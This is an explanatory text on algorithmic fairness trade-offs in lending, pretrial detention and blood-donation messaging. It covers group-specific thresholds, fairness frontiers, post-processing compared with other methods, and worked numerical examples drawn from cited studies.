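A lender may accept a gap of a few percentage points between two groups' selection rates. In *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) analyze demographic parity with a tolerance, which is the largest gap permitted. They prove that as the tolerance grows, both groups' thresholds move steadily back towards the break-even threshold, which maximizes profit. The threshold for the group with the lower selection rate starts below break-even and rises, while the other group's starts above it and falls.

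The previous section's approximation for small threshold changes shows the effect on cost. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might have selection rates that differ by 20 percentage points at a shared threshold of 0.7, with a density of 2 near that threshold in both groups.

| Permitted gap | Threshold for the group selected more | Threshold for the group selected less | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
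| 0 points | 0.750 | 0.650 | $5,000 |
| 5 points | 0.738 | 0.663 | $2,800 |
| 10 points | 0.725 | 0.675 | $1,250 |
| 15 points | 0.713 | 0.688 | $300 |
| 20 points | 0.700 | 0.700 | $0 |

Permitting half of the original gap cuts the cost by three quarters, because the last few points of equality are the most expensive.

Rolf and colleagues also show that a parity requirement is equivalent to putting a price on each group's approvals. In the group with a threshold of 0.65, the lender expects to lose $50 on the marginal loan. It would make the same decisions if it maximized profit while receiving $50 for each approval in that group and paying $50 for each approval in the other. A tighter tolerance makes both amounts larger. A lender that is unwilling to pay $50 per approval should therefore not adopt exact parity in this case.

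A tolerance also changes the calculation for equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, let each group have its own point on the graph, provided neither rate differs between groups by more than a set amount. They again use a linear program to find the best points. In their example, a tolerance of 5 percentage points removed the need for a lottery, because each group's point could move back to the edge of its own hull.

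Jang, Shi and Wang (2022), in *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, present GSTAR, a method that handles several criteria at once. It fits a smooth curve to the scores of each combination of group and outcome and estimates every rate from these curves. It then looks for the thresholds that minimize a weighted sum of the squared error rate and the squared gaps between groups. The user can change the weights without retraining the model, and the method needs at most one pass over the data. GSTAR doesn't assign any decisions by lottery, so it can usually only approximate equalized odds.

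### Why thresholds beat other rules

Instead of thresholds, with a lottery where necessary, the lender could use a more complicated rule, such as favoring certain occupations or approving people in several separate bands of scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for several criteria, no such rule can do better.

Their theorem concerns a court that decides whom to detain before trial. It assumes that defendants' true probabilities of committing a violent crime are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, with no ties. With no fairness requirement, the best rule is one threshold for everyone. If the court must detain an equal share of each group, the best rule is one threshold per group. If it must instead detain an equal share of the defendants in each group who would not commit a violent crime, the best rule is again one threshold per group, but the thresholds differ from those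 in the previous case. This requirement is equal opportunity if release counts as the positive decision. The best rule is unique in all three cases.

The theorem also applies when a court must equalize detention rates only among comparable defendants, such as those with the same number of previous convictions. The court then needs a separate threshold for each combination of group and number of previous convictions.

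When detention rates must be equal across groups, a threshold rule is optimal because, whatever share of a group the court detains, it prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people. The proof for the other case relies on exchanging detained people for released ones. If a court does not use a threshold within some group, it must be detaining some lower-risk members while releasing some higher-risk ones.

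Suppose a court detains ten people who each have a 20% risk of committing a violent crime. On average, releasing them spares eight people who would not have committed one and allows two crimes. The court can then detain 16 people with a 50% risk, which adds eight unnecessary detentions and prevents eight crimes. The number of unnecessary detentions hasn't changed, but the court now detains six more people and prevents six more crimes. Since the court values preventing a crime more than it dislikes detaining one person, the exchange is an improvement. It can keep making such exchanges until it detains only people above a risk threshold.

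The exchange does not change any group's detention rate among people who would not offend, so it works equally well when the court permits a small gap. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, extend the result on selection rates to a maximum permitted gap and to a minimum permitted ratio, which is the form the four-fifths rule takes. A lender that wants a ratio of at least 0.8 at the lowest cost should therefore use group-specific thresholds, though these usually differ from the thresholds for a fixed gap in percentage points.

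Wilms and Heitz prove a much broader result. It applies to any choice between two options when there are two possible outcomes, under these conditions:

- For each outcome, the decision-maker is better off making the right decision than the wrong one.
- The people affected gain or lose by amounts that depend only on the decision, the outcome and possibly their group.
- Fairness is a single number calculated from the groups' average gains. Each average may cover the whole group, only people with a given outcome or only people who received a given decision.
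- The rule may treat each group separately.

Every Pareto-optimal rule then applies one threshold per group to people's true probability of the good outcome. The proof is again that a decision-maker who doesn't use such a threshold can do better by changing how it treats two sets of people in the same group, while keeping the group's average gain constant.

The single number could be a gap in selection rates, true positive rates or positive predictive values. It could also be the average gain of the worst-off group, if the decision-maker cares more about helping that group than about equality. The theorem covers every point on the frontier, so it applies to partial as well as full equality.

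It does not cover equalized odds, which requires two fairness numbers and may require a lottery. It also does not allow gains to vary between individuals in the same group, although a loan is surely worth more to some applicants than to others. Like the earlier theorem, it assumes that the decision-maker knows people's true probabilities, whereas a model provides only estimates.

### When the best rule selects people below a threshold

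Under Wilms and Heitz's theorem, the best rule for a group may be to select the people *below* its threshold and reject those above it.

This cannot happen when fairness means equal selection rates, because everyone selected then counts the same. It can happen when selection helps some people and harms others. Wilms and Heitz give the example of a medical treatment that saves the lives of people who have a disease but has severe side effects for people who don't. They simulate two groups in which a selected person gains 1 if the outcome is good and loses 1 if it is bad, while the decision-maker gains 1 or loses 0.5. The decision-maker therefore breaks even when the probability of a good outcome is one third, as in the previous section, but the selected person benefits on average only when it is above one half. Fairness in this simulation means a small gap between the groups' average gains.

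To narrow the gap, the decision-maker first uses ordinary thresholds. Both groups' thresholds start at one third. When the gap has fallen to 0.18, the first group's threshold is 0.42 and the second group's is zero. The first group's average gain has risen because the decision-maker no longer selects people whom selection would probably harm. In the second group, the decision-maker now selects everyone, including people whom selection will almost certainly harm, so the average gain has fallen.

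To close the rest of the gap, the decision-maker starts rejecting the people in the second group with the *highest* chances of a good outcome. Rejecting someone with a 90% chance lowers the group's total gain by 0.8, and the decision-maker loses 0.85. Rejecting someone with a 60% chance lowers the group's gain by only 0.2, but the decision-maker still loses 0.4. So for the same reduction in the group's gain, the decision-maker loses about half as much by rejecting stronger candidates. At full equality, this policy earned significantly more than the best pair of ordinary thresholds.

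To make the two averages equal, the decision-maker treats the people in the second group whom the treatment will probably harm and withholds it from those it would probably help. This perverse result occurs because the fairness measure improves as much when the better-off group is harmed as when the worse-off group is helped.

Wilms and Heitz note that earlier work found similar rules for equal positive predictive values, where a decision-maker can lower a group's average by choosing its weaker candidates. Baumann's *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also identifies cases in which a constraint that is supposed to improve fairness leaves some subgroups significantly worse off. A lender could avoid such rules by allowing only ordinary thresholds in its grid search, but it would then miss part of the frontier defined by its chosen measure, so it would be better to reconsider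 the measure.

### Methods that do not see the group

Unlike group-specific thresholds, some in-processing methods use group membership only during training. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the resulting model selects the same share of each group as the best group-specific thresholds, it cannot be more accurate than those thresholds, and it is equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions. This is because, for any given selection rate in a group, the most accurate choice is the people with the highest probabilities, and thresholds select exactly those people.

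The better the other features predict group membership, the more closely a blind model can match the thresholds. If they predict it perfectly, a flexible enough model can infer each person's group and apply separate thresholds internally. If they predict it only partly, the model has to favor people who resemble members of the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with 2,000 invented job candidates. Past employers hired purely on experience, which averaged 11 years for the men and five for the women. The women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. An ordinary model predicted the past decisions with 96% accuracy and selected women at 26% of the men's rate. A blind method designed to equalize hiring raised the women's rate to 105% of the men's, but its accuracy was only 74%.

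The blind method achieved this by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom past employers would have hired, and accepted long-haired men with too little experience. Group-specific thresholds would have kept candidates of each sex in order of experience. An employer could also have set them so that no woman lost a job she would otherwise have got. The example is deliberately extreme, but the mechanism is general, and it gives developers a reason to add features that predict group membership but are only weakly related to the outcome.

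Wilms and Heitz observed that one method imitated group-specific thresholds on real data without taking the protected attribute as an input. They used the Adult Income dataset, drawn from the US census, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The method, by Liu and Vicente, trains a series of models that balance accuracy against the gap in selection rates between groups. For comparison, Wilms and Heitz trained an ordinary logistic regression on 5,000 people, also without the protected attribute. They then applied 10,000 pairs of group-specific thresholds to its scores for another 40,222 people.

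The threshold policies were more accurate at every level of fairness, but some of that advantage came from how the other method was trained. The threshold policies were more accurate even at the point of highest accuracy, where both groups should have the same threshold of 0.5 and knowing a person's group should not help. The other method only approximated that cut-off, with decisions that changed gradually around it instead of switching sharply. Choosing the best pairs of thresholds on the same people used to report the results may also have made the threshold policies look slightly better than they are.

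Wilms and Heitz then examined a model from the rival method with a selection gap of 5 percentage points. They sorted people by group and estimated probability and calculated how many the model had selected at each level. The model had in effect lowered the threshold for one group and raised it for the other, though again the cutoffs were not sharp. Wilms and Heitz call this single case anecdotal. The pattern may be common, however, because their theorem implies that any method that gets close to the frontier must make nearly the same decisions as the thresholds. This similarity also complicates any law that permits blind methods but forbids explicit thresholds.

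### Post-processing against its rivals

The theorems compare decision rules that use people's true probabilities. Real models learn from limited data, so training with a fairness goal from the start might produce a better result than adjusting the thresholds afterwards. Cruz and Hardt tested this by training 11,000 models on six datasets, five of them built from the American Community Survey to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance. The main experiments compared four racial groups and measured fairness by the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

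For each dataset, researchers trained 1,000 models, using four standard model types alone and in combination with five pre-processing and in-processing methods. They then took the most accurate model, regardless of its fairness, and varied its group-specific thresholds. On every dataset, the resulting policies matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

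This contradicted many papers that had reported improvements over post-processing. Cruz and Hardt identify two flaws in such comparisons. Researchers often required post-processing to equalize error rates exactly while allowing the new method some leeway, which gave it an advantage in accuracy. They also often built the two methods on different underlying models, so one method could look better only because its model was better.

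To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt use a technique they call unprocessing. They take a model trained for fairness and reset its group-specific thresholds to whatever gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's scores are and lets them compare it with other models on equal terms.

On three of the five survey datasets, the model with the best scores was trained with a fairness method. Such methods can therefore be useful, but the benefit comes from better scores, and adjusting the thresholds on those scores still produced the best policies. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may partly explain the improvement, since one of the in-processing methods took about ten times as long to train as the standard model.

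Their results have limits. They measured accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake equally, whereas a lender loses more from a default than from a missed customer. They could test only methods with usable public code. They also studied only data in tables, not images or text, though most lenders and public agencies work with tables of personal data.

Post-processing can also fail badly. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that Woodworth and colleagues constructed examples in 2017 in which it is not optimal. To see how this can happen, suppose that 90% of group A and 10% of group B repay, that the groups are equally large, and that a model may use only one feature. Group membership predicts repayment with 90% accuracy. Payment history predicts it with 88% accuracy, and is equally accurate for repayers and defaulters in both groups.

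A model trained only for accuracy will use only group membership, so everyone in a group gets the same score. No threshold set in post-processing can then separate repayers from defaulters within a group, because the scores contain no information about payment history. To achieve equalized odds, the lender has to approve the same share of each group at random, and those decisions are right only half the time. A model trained with equalized odds as a goal would use payment history instead, satisfy equalized odds and keep its 88% accuracy.

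Such failures require a score that is far from the best possible one. Hardt and colleagues prove a limit on the extra loss from post-processing for equal opportunity and equalized odds. They compare the model's score with the ideal score, each person's true probability of the outcome given all the available features. Within each combination of group and outcome, they compare the shares of people whom the two scores place above the same threshold. If these shares never differ by more than d at any threshold, and the loss from each decision lies between 0 and 1, the average loss after post-processing is at most 2√2 × d higher than that of the best possible fair rule. With a d of 2 percentage points, the extra loss is at most 5.7 points. Jang and colleagues derive a tighter limit of 2 × d for their own method, or 4 points in this case.

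In the invented case the difference is very large, so the limit offers no protection. Cruz and Hardt suspect the difference is small in their survey data, because modern methods already predict well from tabular data. A lender cannot measure the difference directly because it never sees the ideal score, but it can try several kinds of model and keep the one that predicts best in each group. Hardt and colleagues recommend investing in better features and more data first, and adjusting the thresholds only when that is no longer possible.

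## How do the policies cluster when many threshold pairs are tried?

The grid search described above evaluates every pair of thresholds but keeps only the frontier. Plotting all the pairs also shows which combinations of fairness are unreachable and how much economic value varies among the others. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (Enouen, Sun and Liu, 2023) plotted many threshold pairs on three axes: equality in who gets treated, equality in outcomes among the people treated, and economic value. The policies clustered around a roughly triangular surface. Along one edge, a decision-maker could trade one kind of fairness for the other while economic value stayed similar.

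### A blood bank's text messages

The data come from a Chinese blood bank that was testing whether text messages bring in donors. It texted randomly chosen people an invitation to give blood in exchange for a small grocery coupon, and sent others nothing. The dataset covers 60,000 potential donors, with 34 facts about each, such as age, gender and donation history. It also records whether each person donated and, if so, how much (200, 300 or 400 ml).

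Enouen and colleagues valued 200 ml of blood at 220 RMB (Chinese yuan), the coupon at 40 RMB and each message at 1 RMB. For details, they refer to *A Prescriptive Analytics Framework for Optimal Policy Deployment Using Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, by McFowland, Gangarapu and colleagues. Without any messages, 0.69% of people donated, for an average value of 2.57 RMB per person. That is about 370 RMB per donation, which corresponds to roughly 340 ml of blood.

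The researchers trained one model on people who had received a message and another on people who hadn't. The score is the difference between the two models' predictions, and it estimates how much a message would raise someone's chance of donating. The bank messages everyone whose score is at or above a threshold, and can set different thresholds for men and women.

Unlike a calibrated repayment score, this score doesn't determine what a positive decision is worth. Suppose every donor gives 200 ml. A message that raises one person's chance of donating from 0% to 1% earns the bank 0.80 RMB on average, after paying for the coupon and the message. A message that raises another person's chance from 2% to 3% earns nothing, because the bank also gives coupons to people who would have donated anyway. Both people have the same score, so even the best shared threshold may not maximize value.

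Two ratios measure fairness:

treatment fairness = share of one sex messaged / share of the other sex messaged

outcome fairness = average outcome among messaged people of one sex / average outcome among messaged people of the other

The researchers invert any ratio above 100%, so the maximum is 100%, which means equality. Treatment fairness is the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, and outcome fairness resembles predictive parity. If the bank messages 60% of men and 30% of women, treatment fairness is 50%. If 1.2% of the messaged men and 0.9% of the messaged women then donate, outcome fairness is 75%.

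It is not obvious which sex an unequal policy favors here, because each message contains both a coupon offer and a request to donate blood. Enouen and colleagues leave open whether receiving more messages is an advantage or a burden.

### Evaluating a policy that nobody has used

The blood bank never ran any of these threshold policies. Random assignment lets researchers estimate what each would have achieved:

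1. Choose a threshold for each sex, and work out whom the policy would message.
2. Keep the people whose actual treatment matches the policy. These are the people it would message who did get a message, and the people it would leave alone who got none.
3. Average the value of their donations, minus the cost of coupons and messages.
4. Repeat for the next pair of thresholds, using the same experiment.

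For example, suppose a bank messages a random half of 10,000 people. A policy that would message 6,000 of them matches the actual treatment of about 5,000 people, 3,000 who got a message and 2,000 who didn't. If 36 of the 3,000 and 14 of the 2,000 donated, the policy's estimated donation rate is 50 in 5,000, or 1%. Who matched was random, so on average these 5,000 people resemble the full 10,000.

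If the bank had messaged 80% of people, the matching group would contain 4,800 people with a message and only 800 without one. At the same donation rates, a simple average would give 1.13%, which is too high because people with messages are overrepresented. The remedy is to weight each person by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received:

estimated value = (1/n) × sum over matching people of (value / probability of their treatment).

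The 4,800 then count as 6,000 and the 800 as 4,000, which restores the estimate of 1%.

This requires that everyone had some chance of each treatment. A lender's ordinary records don't meet that condition because nobody below its threshold got a loan, so they can't show how the extra loans under a more lenient policy would have turned out. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) gets around the problem in a simulation of lending with a cut-off of 620 by reversing each decision with a probability of 10%. A real lender doing this would have to make some loans it expected to lose money on. For sensitive settings such as medicine, Enouen and colleagues suggest switching at random between two algorithms that experts have already vetted, though this gives information only about people on whom the algorithms disagree.

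The method also assumes that messaging one person doesn't affect whether another donates, which may not hold here. One of the three researchers had earlier helped to run a trial among 80,000 people that tested how text messages could use recipients' social ties to encourage blood donation (registered in *Optimal Design to Motivate Blood Donation*, Gao, Jin and Sun, 2015). If the dataset comes from that trial, some people who got no message may have donated because a friend got one.

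### Why the policies form a triangle

The policies formed a triangle on a chart of treatment fairness against outcome fairness, with one corner at 100% treatment fairness. No policy achieved full equality on both measures. The bank had to message a larger share of men to bring the outcomes of messaged men and women closer together.

This happens because men were more likely than women to donate when offered a coupon. When the bank messages more men, it reaches men who are less likely to respond, so the average response among messaged men falls. When it messages fewer women, it keeps those most likely to donate, so their average rises. This is the same conflict between equal selection and equal predictive value, and it existed before anyone used an algorithm. When messages were sent at random, treatment fairness was 97.5% but outcome fairness was only 62.8%.

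The way the ratios work explains the other two corners. Treatment fairness falls whether the bank favors men or women, so both kinds of policy lie to the left of the equal-treatment corner. Outcome fairness rises as the bank shifts messages towards men and falls as it shifts them towards women, which separates the two kinds. The lender from the earlier sections, with 1,000 applicants in each group, produces the same shape, with its group A corresponding to the men.

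| Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of positive predictive values | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 100% | 88% | $100,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 83% | 92% | $130,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 98% | $130,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 30% | 74% | $30,000 |

The first row is near the equal-treatment corner, the third is near the corner where outcomes are most equal, and the last is in the remaining corner, where both ratios are low. The lender can move from the first row to the third without losing profit, but the policy in the last row is much less profitable. Under that policy, the lender rejects many good applicants in group A and accepts everyone in group B.

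Enouen and colleagues found a similar edge when they added economic value as a third axis. Policies along this edge, which they call a "ridge of fairness", had similar value but different mixtures of treatment and outcome fairness. They also plotted policies from an existing simulation of college admissions by number of graduates and number of minority students admitted. One policy on the frontier of this plot achieved equal treatment, but none achieved predictive parity.

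### Four policies on held-out data

The researchers selected four policies for a neural network's scores and tested them on people whose data they had not used to choose the thresholds. One was the default policy, and each of the others maximized one of the three objectives.

| Policy | Value per person (RMB) | Treatment fairness | Outcome fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.91 ± 0.14 | 92.0% | 55.2% |
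| Highest value | 3.17 ± 0.31 | 33.7% | 70.7% |
| Most equal treatment | 2.93 ± 0.09 | 98.1% | 58.8% |
| Most equal outcomes | 2.95 ± 0.15 | 54.6% | 76.9% |

The policy with the most equal treatment appears to improve on the default without a trade-off. It scores 6.1 percentage points higher on treatment fairness and 3.6 points higher on outcome fairness, and earns 0.02 RMB more. The policy with the most equal outcomes also earns slightly more than the default. It gains 21.7 points of outcome fairness but loses 37.4 points of treatment fairness.

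Compared with the highest-value policy, the policy with the most equal treatment yields 0.24 RMB less per person, a loss of 7.6%, or about 14,400 RMB across 60,000 people. It raises treatment fairness by 64.4 points but lowers outcome fairness by 11.9. The policy with the most equal outcomes does better than the highest-value policy on both fairness measures, by 20.9 and 6.2 points, but yields 0.22 RMB less per person. On these estimates, only the default of the four policies is off the frontier. Whether fairness appears to cost anything therefore depends on which policy is the benchmark.

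The estimates are too uncertain to rank the policies by value. The highest-value policy leads the default by 0.26 RMB, but the uncertainty in that difference is about 0.34 RMB if the ± figures are standard errors and the estimates are independent. The uncertainty may be somewhat smaller, because the same people help to evaluate several policies and some errors cancel. Calculating the difference directly on those people would show how much smaller it is.

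The ± figures also seem too small. About 1% of people donate, and a donation is worth roughly 300 RMB after the coupon, so the standard deviation of value across individuals is about 30 RMB. Even if all 60,000 people matched a policy, its average value would have a standard error of about 0.12 RMB. The spread given for the policy with the most equal treatment is 0.09 RMB, even though its evaluation used only some of those people.

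Treatment fairness is much more certain than outcome fairness, because measuring it requires only counting whom a policy would message, while outcome fairness depends on the few who donate. If 100 messaged men and 100 messaged women donated, the ratio of their donation rates would have a standard error of about 14% of its value, or 8 percentage points for a ratio of 58%. The 3.6-point improvement over the default could easily be noise, while the 21.7-point improvement is more likely to be real. The default model's outcome fairness varies by a similar amount across three of the study's tables, at 62.0%, 57.4% and 55.2%.

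Thresholds are often chosen from an experiment by picking the policy with the highest measured value, but this method is sensitive to this kind of noise. In *Regret Analysis in Threshold Policy Design*, Crippa (2024) proposes smoothing the estimated value before finding its peak. Smoothing leads to better policies in many of the settings Crippa considers, and in a real example the two methods gave noticeably different treatment recommendations.

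### How flat is the edge?

The flatness is partly because the people a policy adds or drops near the most valuable thresholds are close to break-even, so small threshold changes cost little. Most of the value also comes from people who would donate without a message. Sending no messages was worth 2.57 RMB per person, 88% of the default policy's value in the table above. Any sensible policy therefore earns close to 3 RMB, and percentage differences in total value look small.

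The policies differ proportionally more when their value is measured against sending no messages. The default policy earns about 0.34 RMB per person more than sending nothing, and the highest-value policy earns about 0.60 RMB more. These figures combine two separate evaluations and are very uncertain, but they suggest that the default could be missing a large part of what targeting can achieve. Policies along the edge may appear similar in value partly because the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

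The three-dimensional picture also looks tidier than the data because Enouen and colleagues replaced the individual policies with a smooth surface to make it easier to read. They found similar surfaces for a support vector machine and a random forest, two other standard types of model, and take this as a sign that the pattern comes from the data and not from one algorithm. That is plausible, given the gap in outcomes under random messaging, but all three surfaces rely on the same people and the same few hundred donations, so they don't show that another organization would find a flat edge.

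The study's other real dataset can't answer this question because the researchers measured only treatment fairness on it. It covers 100,000 customers of the online retailer Collage.com, some of whom received an email offering a gift for each friend they referred. The researchers considered outcome fairness less meaningful here because the person who might be exploited is the referred friend, not the customer who gets the email.

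In a separate test, the researchers removed the neural network's learned interaction between gender and weight instead of using group-specific thresholds. Treatment fairness rose from 92.4% to 98.6% and outcome fairness from 57.4% to 59.7%, while value stayed at 2.98 RMB. This is almost the same result as the threshold policy with the most equal treatment. Thresholds could raise outcome fairness much further, to 76.9%, but only by treating the sexes very differently.

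### Shared, group-specific and randomized policies

Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, compare whole frontiers for four families of policy: shared and group-specific, each with either fixed or randomized decisions. The randomized policies replace the sharp cut-off with a gradual one:

chance of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(score − γ))).

Someone who scores exactly γ has a 50% chance of approval. A large β makes the rule behave almost like a fixed threshold, while a small β gives people with quite different scores similar chances of approval. The experiments used 100 values of γ and ten of β on five datasets, two of them synthetic and the others covering German credit applicants, Home Credit borrowers and intensive-care patients with sepsis.

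The fairness measures are based on how much people benefit from decisions. In the German credit data, an applicant gains 10 points from a loan they repay, loses 5 from a loan they default on, and loses 1 if the lender rejects them when they would have repaid. One version of fairness minimizes the gap between the groups' average benefits, and the other maximizes the average benefit of the worse-off group.

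To compare frontiers, the researchers draw a rectangle from a poor reference point to an ideal point that combines the best value and the best fairness any policy achieved. They calculate the fraction of the rectangle's area where at least one policy does as well or better on both objectives. A higher fraction means the decision-maker has better compromises to choose from. The results below are for held-out data and the gap between groups.

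| Dataset | Shared, fixed | Shared, randomized | Group-specific, fixed | Group-specific, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic credit | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic hiring | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| German credit | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Home Credit | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Sepsis patients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Using a separate rule for each group improved the frontier far more than randomizing a shared rule did. A fixed shared threshold gave the decision-maker few good compromises on any dataset, and for the sepsis patients the frontier on held-out data shrank to a single policy. When fairness meant helping the worse-off group, the policy families differed much less. Fixed shared thresholds scored between 0.80 and 0.89, fixed group-specific thresholds scored between 0.85 and 0.98, and randomization changed these results by at most 0.02.

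When Gupta and colleagues plotted every shared policy they had tried, the randomized policies also clustered, with those that had the same β lying close together. The clusters shrank as decisions became more random, because moving a very gradual cut-off barely changes anyone's chance of approval. On most datasets, nearly fixed policies produced both the highest and the lowest benefit for the worse-off group, so the choice of threshold mattered most for those policies.

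Randomizing between two policies can help when one favors men and the other favors women. If a lender uses each policy half the time, its expected profit is halfway between theirs, but their gaps partly cancel, so the combined gap is smaller than the average of the two. Gupta and colleagues conclude that this improves the frontier when the decision-maker gains much more from a good approval than it loses from a bad one. In their tests on synthetic credit data, the benefit was negligible whenever the loss was at least as large as the gain. The lender in the earlier sections, which gains $300 and loses $700, would fall into that category.

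These results seem to conflict with Wilms and Heitz's theorem that fixed group-specific thresholds are always enough for a single fairness measure. But the theorem also allows rules that select people below a threshold, whereas the fixed policies here select only people above one. With the benefits assumed for German applicants, a loan harms anyone whose chance of repaying is below 5/16, or about 31%, and the best rule may then be one of the perverse ones described in the previous section. A gradual cut-off is partway towards such a rule because it rejects some strong applicants and accepts some weak ones.

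### The same applicants, two different frontiers

The frontier's shape also depends on how much the decision-maker can lose. In the German credit experiment by Gupta and colleagues, a default cost the lender only 1% of the loan. Group-specific policies could then do nearly as much as possible for the worse-off sex while keeping about 98% of the maximum profit, but completely closing the gap between the sexes reduced profit to less than 75% of the maximum.

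In *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2022) used the same dataset and the same benefits for applicants, but assumed that the bank earns 10% interest and loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults, so it breaks even only at a 91% chance of repayment. They tried 40,804 combinations of thresholds for men and women, including rules that select people below a threshold, and found 35 policies on the frontier, most of which would lose the bank money.

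Hertweck and colleagues also defined fairness differently, as the average benefit of the worse-off sex among people who would repay. This definition ignores harm to defaulters, so the fairest policy lends to everyone who would repay, however many defaulters it also accepts. They suggest three of the profitable policies as good compromises. Moving from these towards the most profitable policy would greatly reduce fairness for a small gain in profit.

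## When is a gain in fairness free, and when must it be paid for?

A gain in fairness is free if a change of thresholds narrows a gap between groups and the decision-maker earns at least as much as before, even if some applicants lose loans. Free gains arise in a few situations. In all others, a lender has to give up profit or accept a worse result on another fairness measure. Most of the examples below use the lender from earlier sections, with 1,000 applicants in each group, a $300 gain from a repaid loan, a $700 loss from a default and a break-even probability of 0.7.

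### A policy that was off the frontier

Suppose the lender is overcautious and approves only applicants who score 0.9. It approves 30% of group A and 10% of group B, and earns $80,000. If it lowers group B's threshold to 0.8, it approves 30% of each group and earns $100,000, because the 200 new borrowers each have an 80% chance of repaying, which makes them profitable on average. The lender still turns away profitable applicants in group A.

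Systems in real use can be just as far from the frontier. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) compared COMPAS, the reoffending score, with simple models that used only a defendant's age and number of previous offences and whose error was within about 1% of COMPAS's. On a scale from 0 to 1, COMPAS rated black defendants 0.19 higher than white defendants on average. Among the comparable models, the difference ranged from 0.12 higher to 0.06 lower, so a court could have narrowed the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. But among people who did not reoffend, the smallest gap in any comparable model was 0.04, against 0.17 for COMPAS, and removing that remainder would probably have reduced accuracy. The data left out defendants who stayed in jail.

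Whether a policy is off the frontier depends on which alternatives count as available. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, consider every possible way of selecting people from a fixed population, including rules that use knowledge of who will repay. They prove that if the existing policy performs below a certain level, some alternative equalizes selection rates at no loss. With perfect foresight, this lender would lend to all 1,430 repayers and earn $429,000. It could then equalize selection rates by rejecting 90 repayers in group A at a cost of $300 each, so the level for this lender is a profit of $402,000.

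With its actual score, the lender earns at most $130,000, or $120,000 with equal selection rates. The theorem therefore guarantees a free alternative that no threshold on this score can achieve. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable model may not be able to achieve it either. The calculation still shows that the trade-off arises because the lender doesn't know who will repay, which also accounts for most of its lost profit. With a better score, equal selection could be more profitable than unequal selection is now.

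### A score that means different things in different groups

In Google Research's interactive demonstration, by Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Moritz Hardt, blue and orange applicants are equally likely to repay overall, but their scores are distributed differently. The most profitable threshold is higher for the blue group than for the orange group. The most profitable shared threshold gives the orange group fewer loans. A loan earns or loses the same amount in both groups, so the break-even rule implies that a given score near the threshold means a higher chance of repayment in the orange group.

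Suppose a score of 60 means a 0.7 chance of repayment for blue applicants and a 0.8 chance for orange applicants. A shared threshold of 60 is right for the blue group because the lender breaks even on blue applicants with that score. It is too high for the orange group, where the lender might break even at a score of 50. If 100 orange applicants are spread evenly between 50 and 60, their average chance of repaying is about 0.75, and a loan to one of them is worth about $50 to the lender on average. Lowering the orange threshold to 50 therefore earns the lender about $5,000 and gives the orange group 100 more loans. The lender would make the same decisions if it converted each group's scores into repayment probabilities and applied a shared threshold of 0.7.

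The most profitable split can also widen a disparity. If the lender already approved a larger share of orange applicants than blue ones, the same correction would increase the difference. COMPAS overstated women's risk, and Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Wisconsin has adopted separate tools for women and men to avoid this bias. If a court already releases a larger share of women than men, correcting the scores would lead it to release even more women and would also widen the gap in release rates, although the court would now treat women and men with the same risk alike.

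Groups that repay equally can be approved unequally for another reason, which thresholds cannot fix for free. In Gradient Institute's *Fairness Demo*, a simulated lender also serves two groups with the same ability to repay, but it cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones well enough from its data to treat the groups equally.

A small example shows why the remedy differs. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 65% of each would repay. A score calibrated in both groups separates the first into 50 people with a 0.9 chance of repaying and 50 with a 0.4 chance, but gives everyone in the second 0.65. The lender approves 50 people from the first group and nobody from the second. If it approved 50 people from the second group by lottery, it would expect to lose $2,500 on them. If it instead found information that separated the second group as accurately as the first, it could approve the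 50 people most likely to repay and expect to earn $10,000.

A calibration check would not reveal this problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that deliberately scores applicants only by neighborhood and ignores their income and credit history. If people of different races in the same neighborhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier areas.

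### Applicants near break-even

A lender can also narrow a gap by changing its decisions about applicants on whom it would roughly break even, as in the worked example. With a finer score, these gains in fairness cost the lender a little money, and they end once it runs out of such applicants.

The choice of model can also improve fairness. Models with nearly equal performance, together called a Rashomon set, can select quite different people. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reports that deliberately searching such a set can often eliminate disparities with a small loss of accuracy. Picking the fairest of many randomly generated models gave mixed results.

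### Records that misstate outcomes

If the records are biased against one group, a fairness requirement can raise true economic value while appearing to lower it. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that equal opportunity can correct for this bias under certain conditions, even though the decision-maker sees only the biased data.

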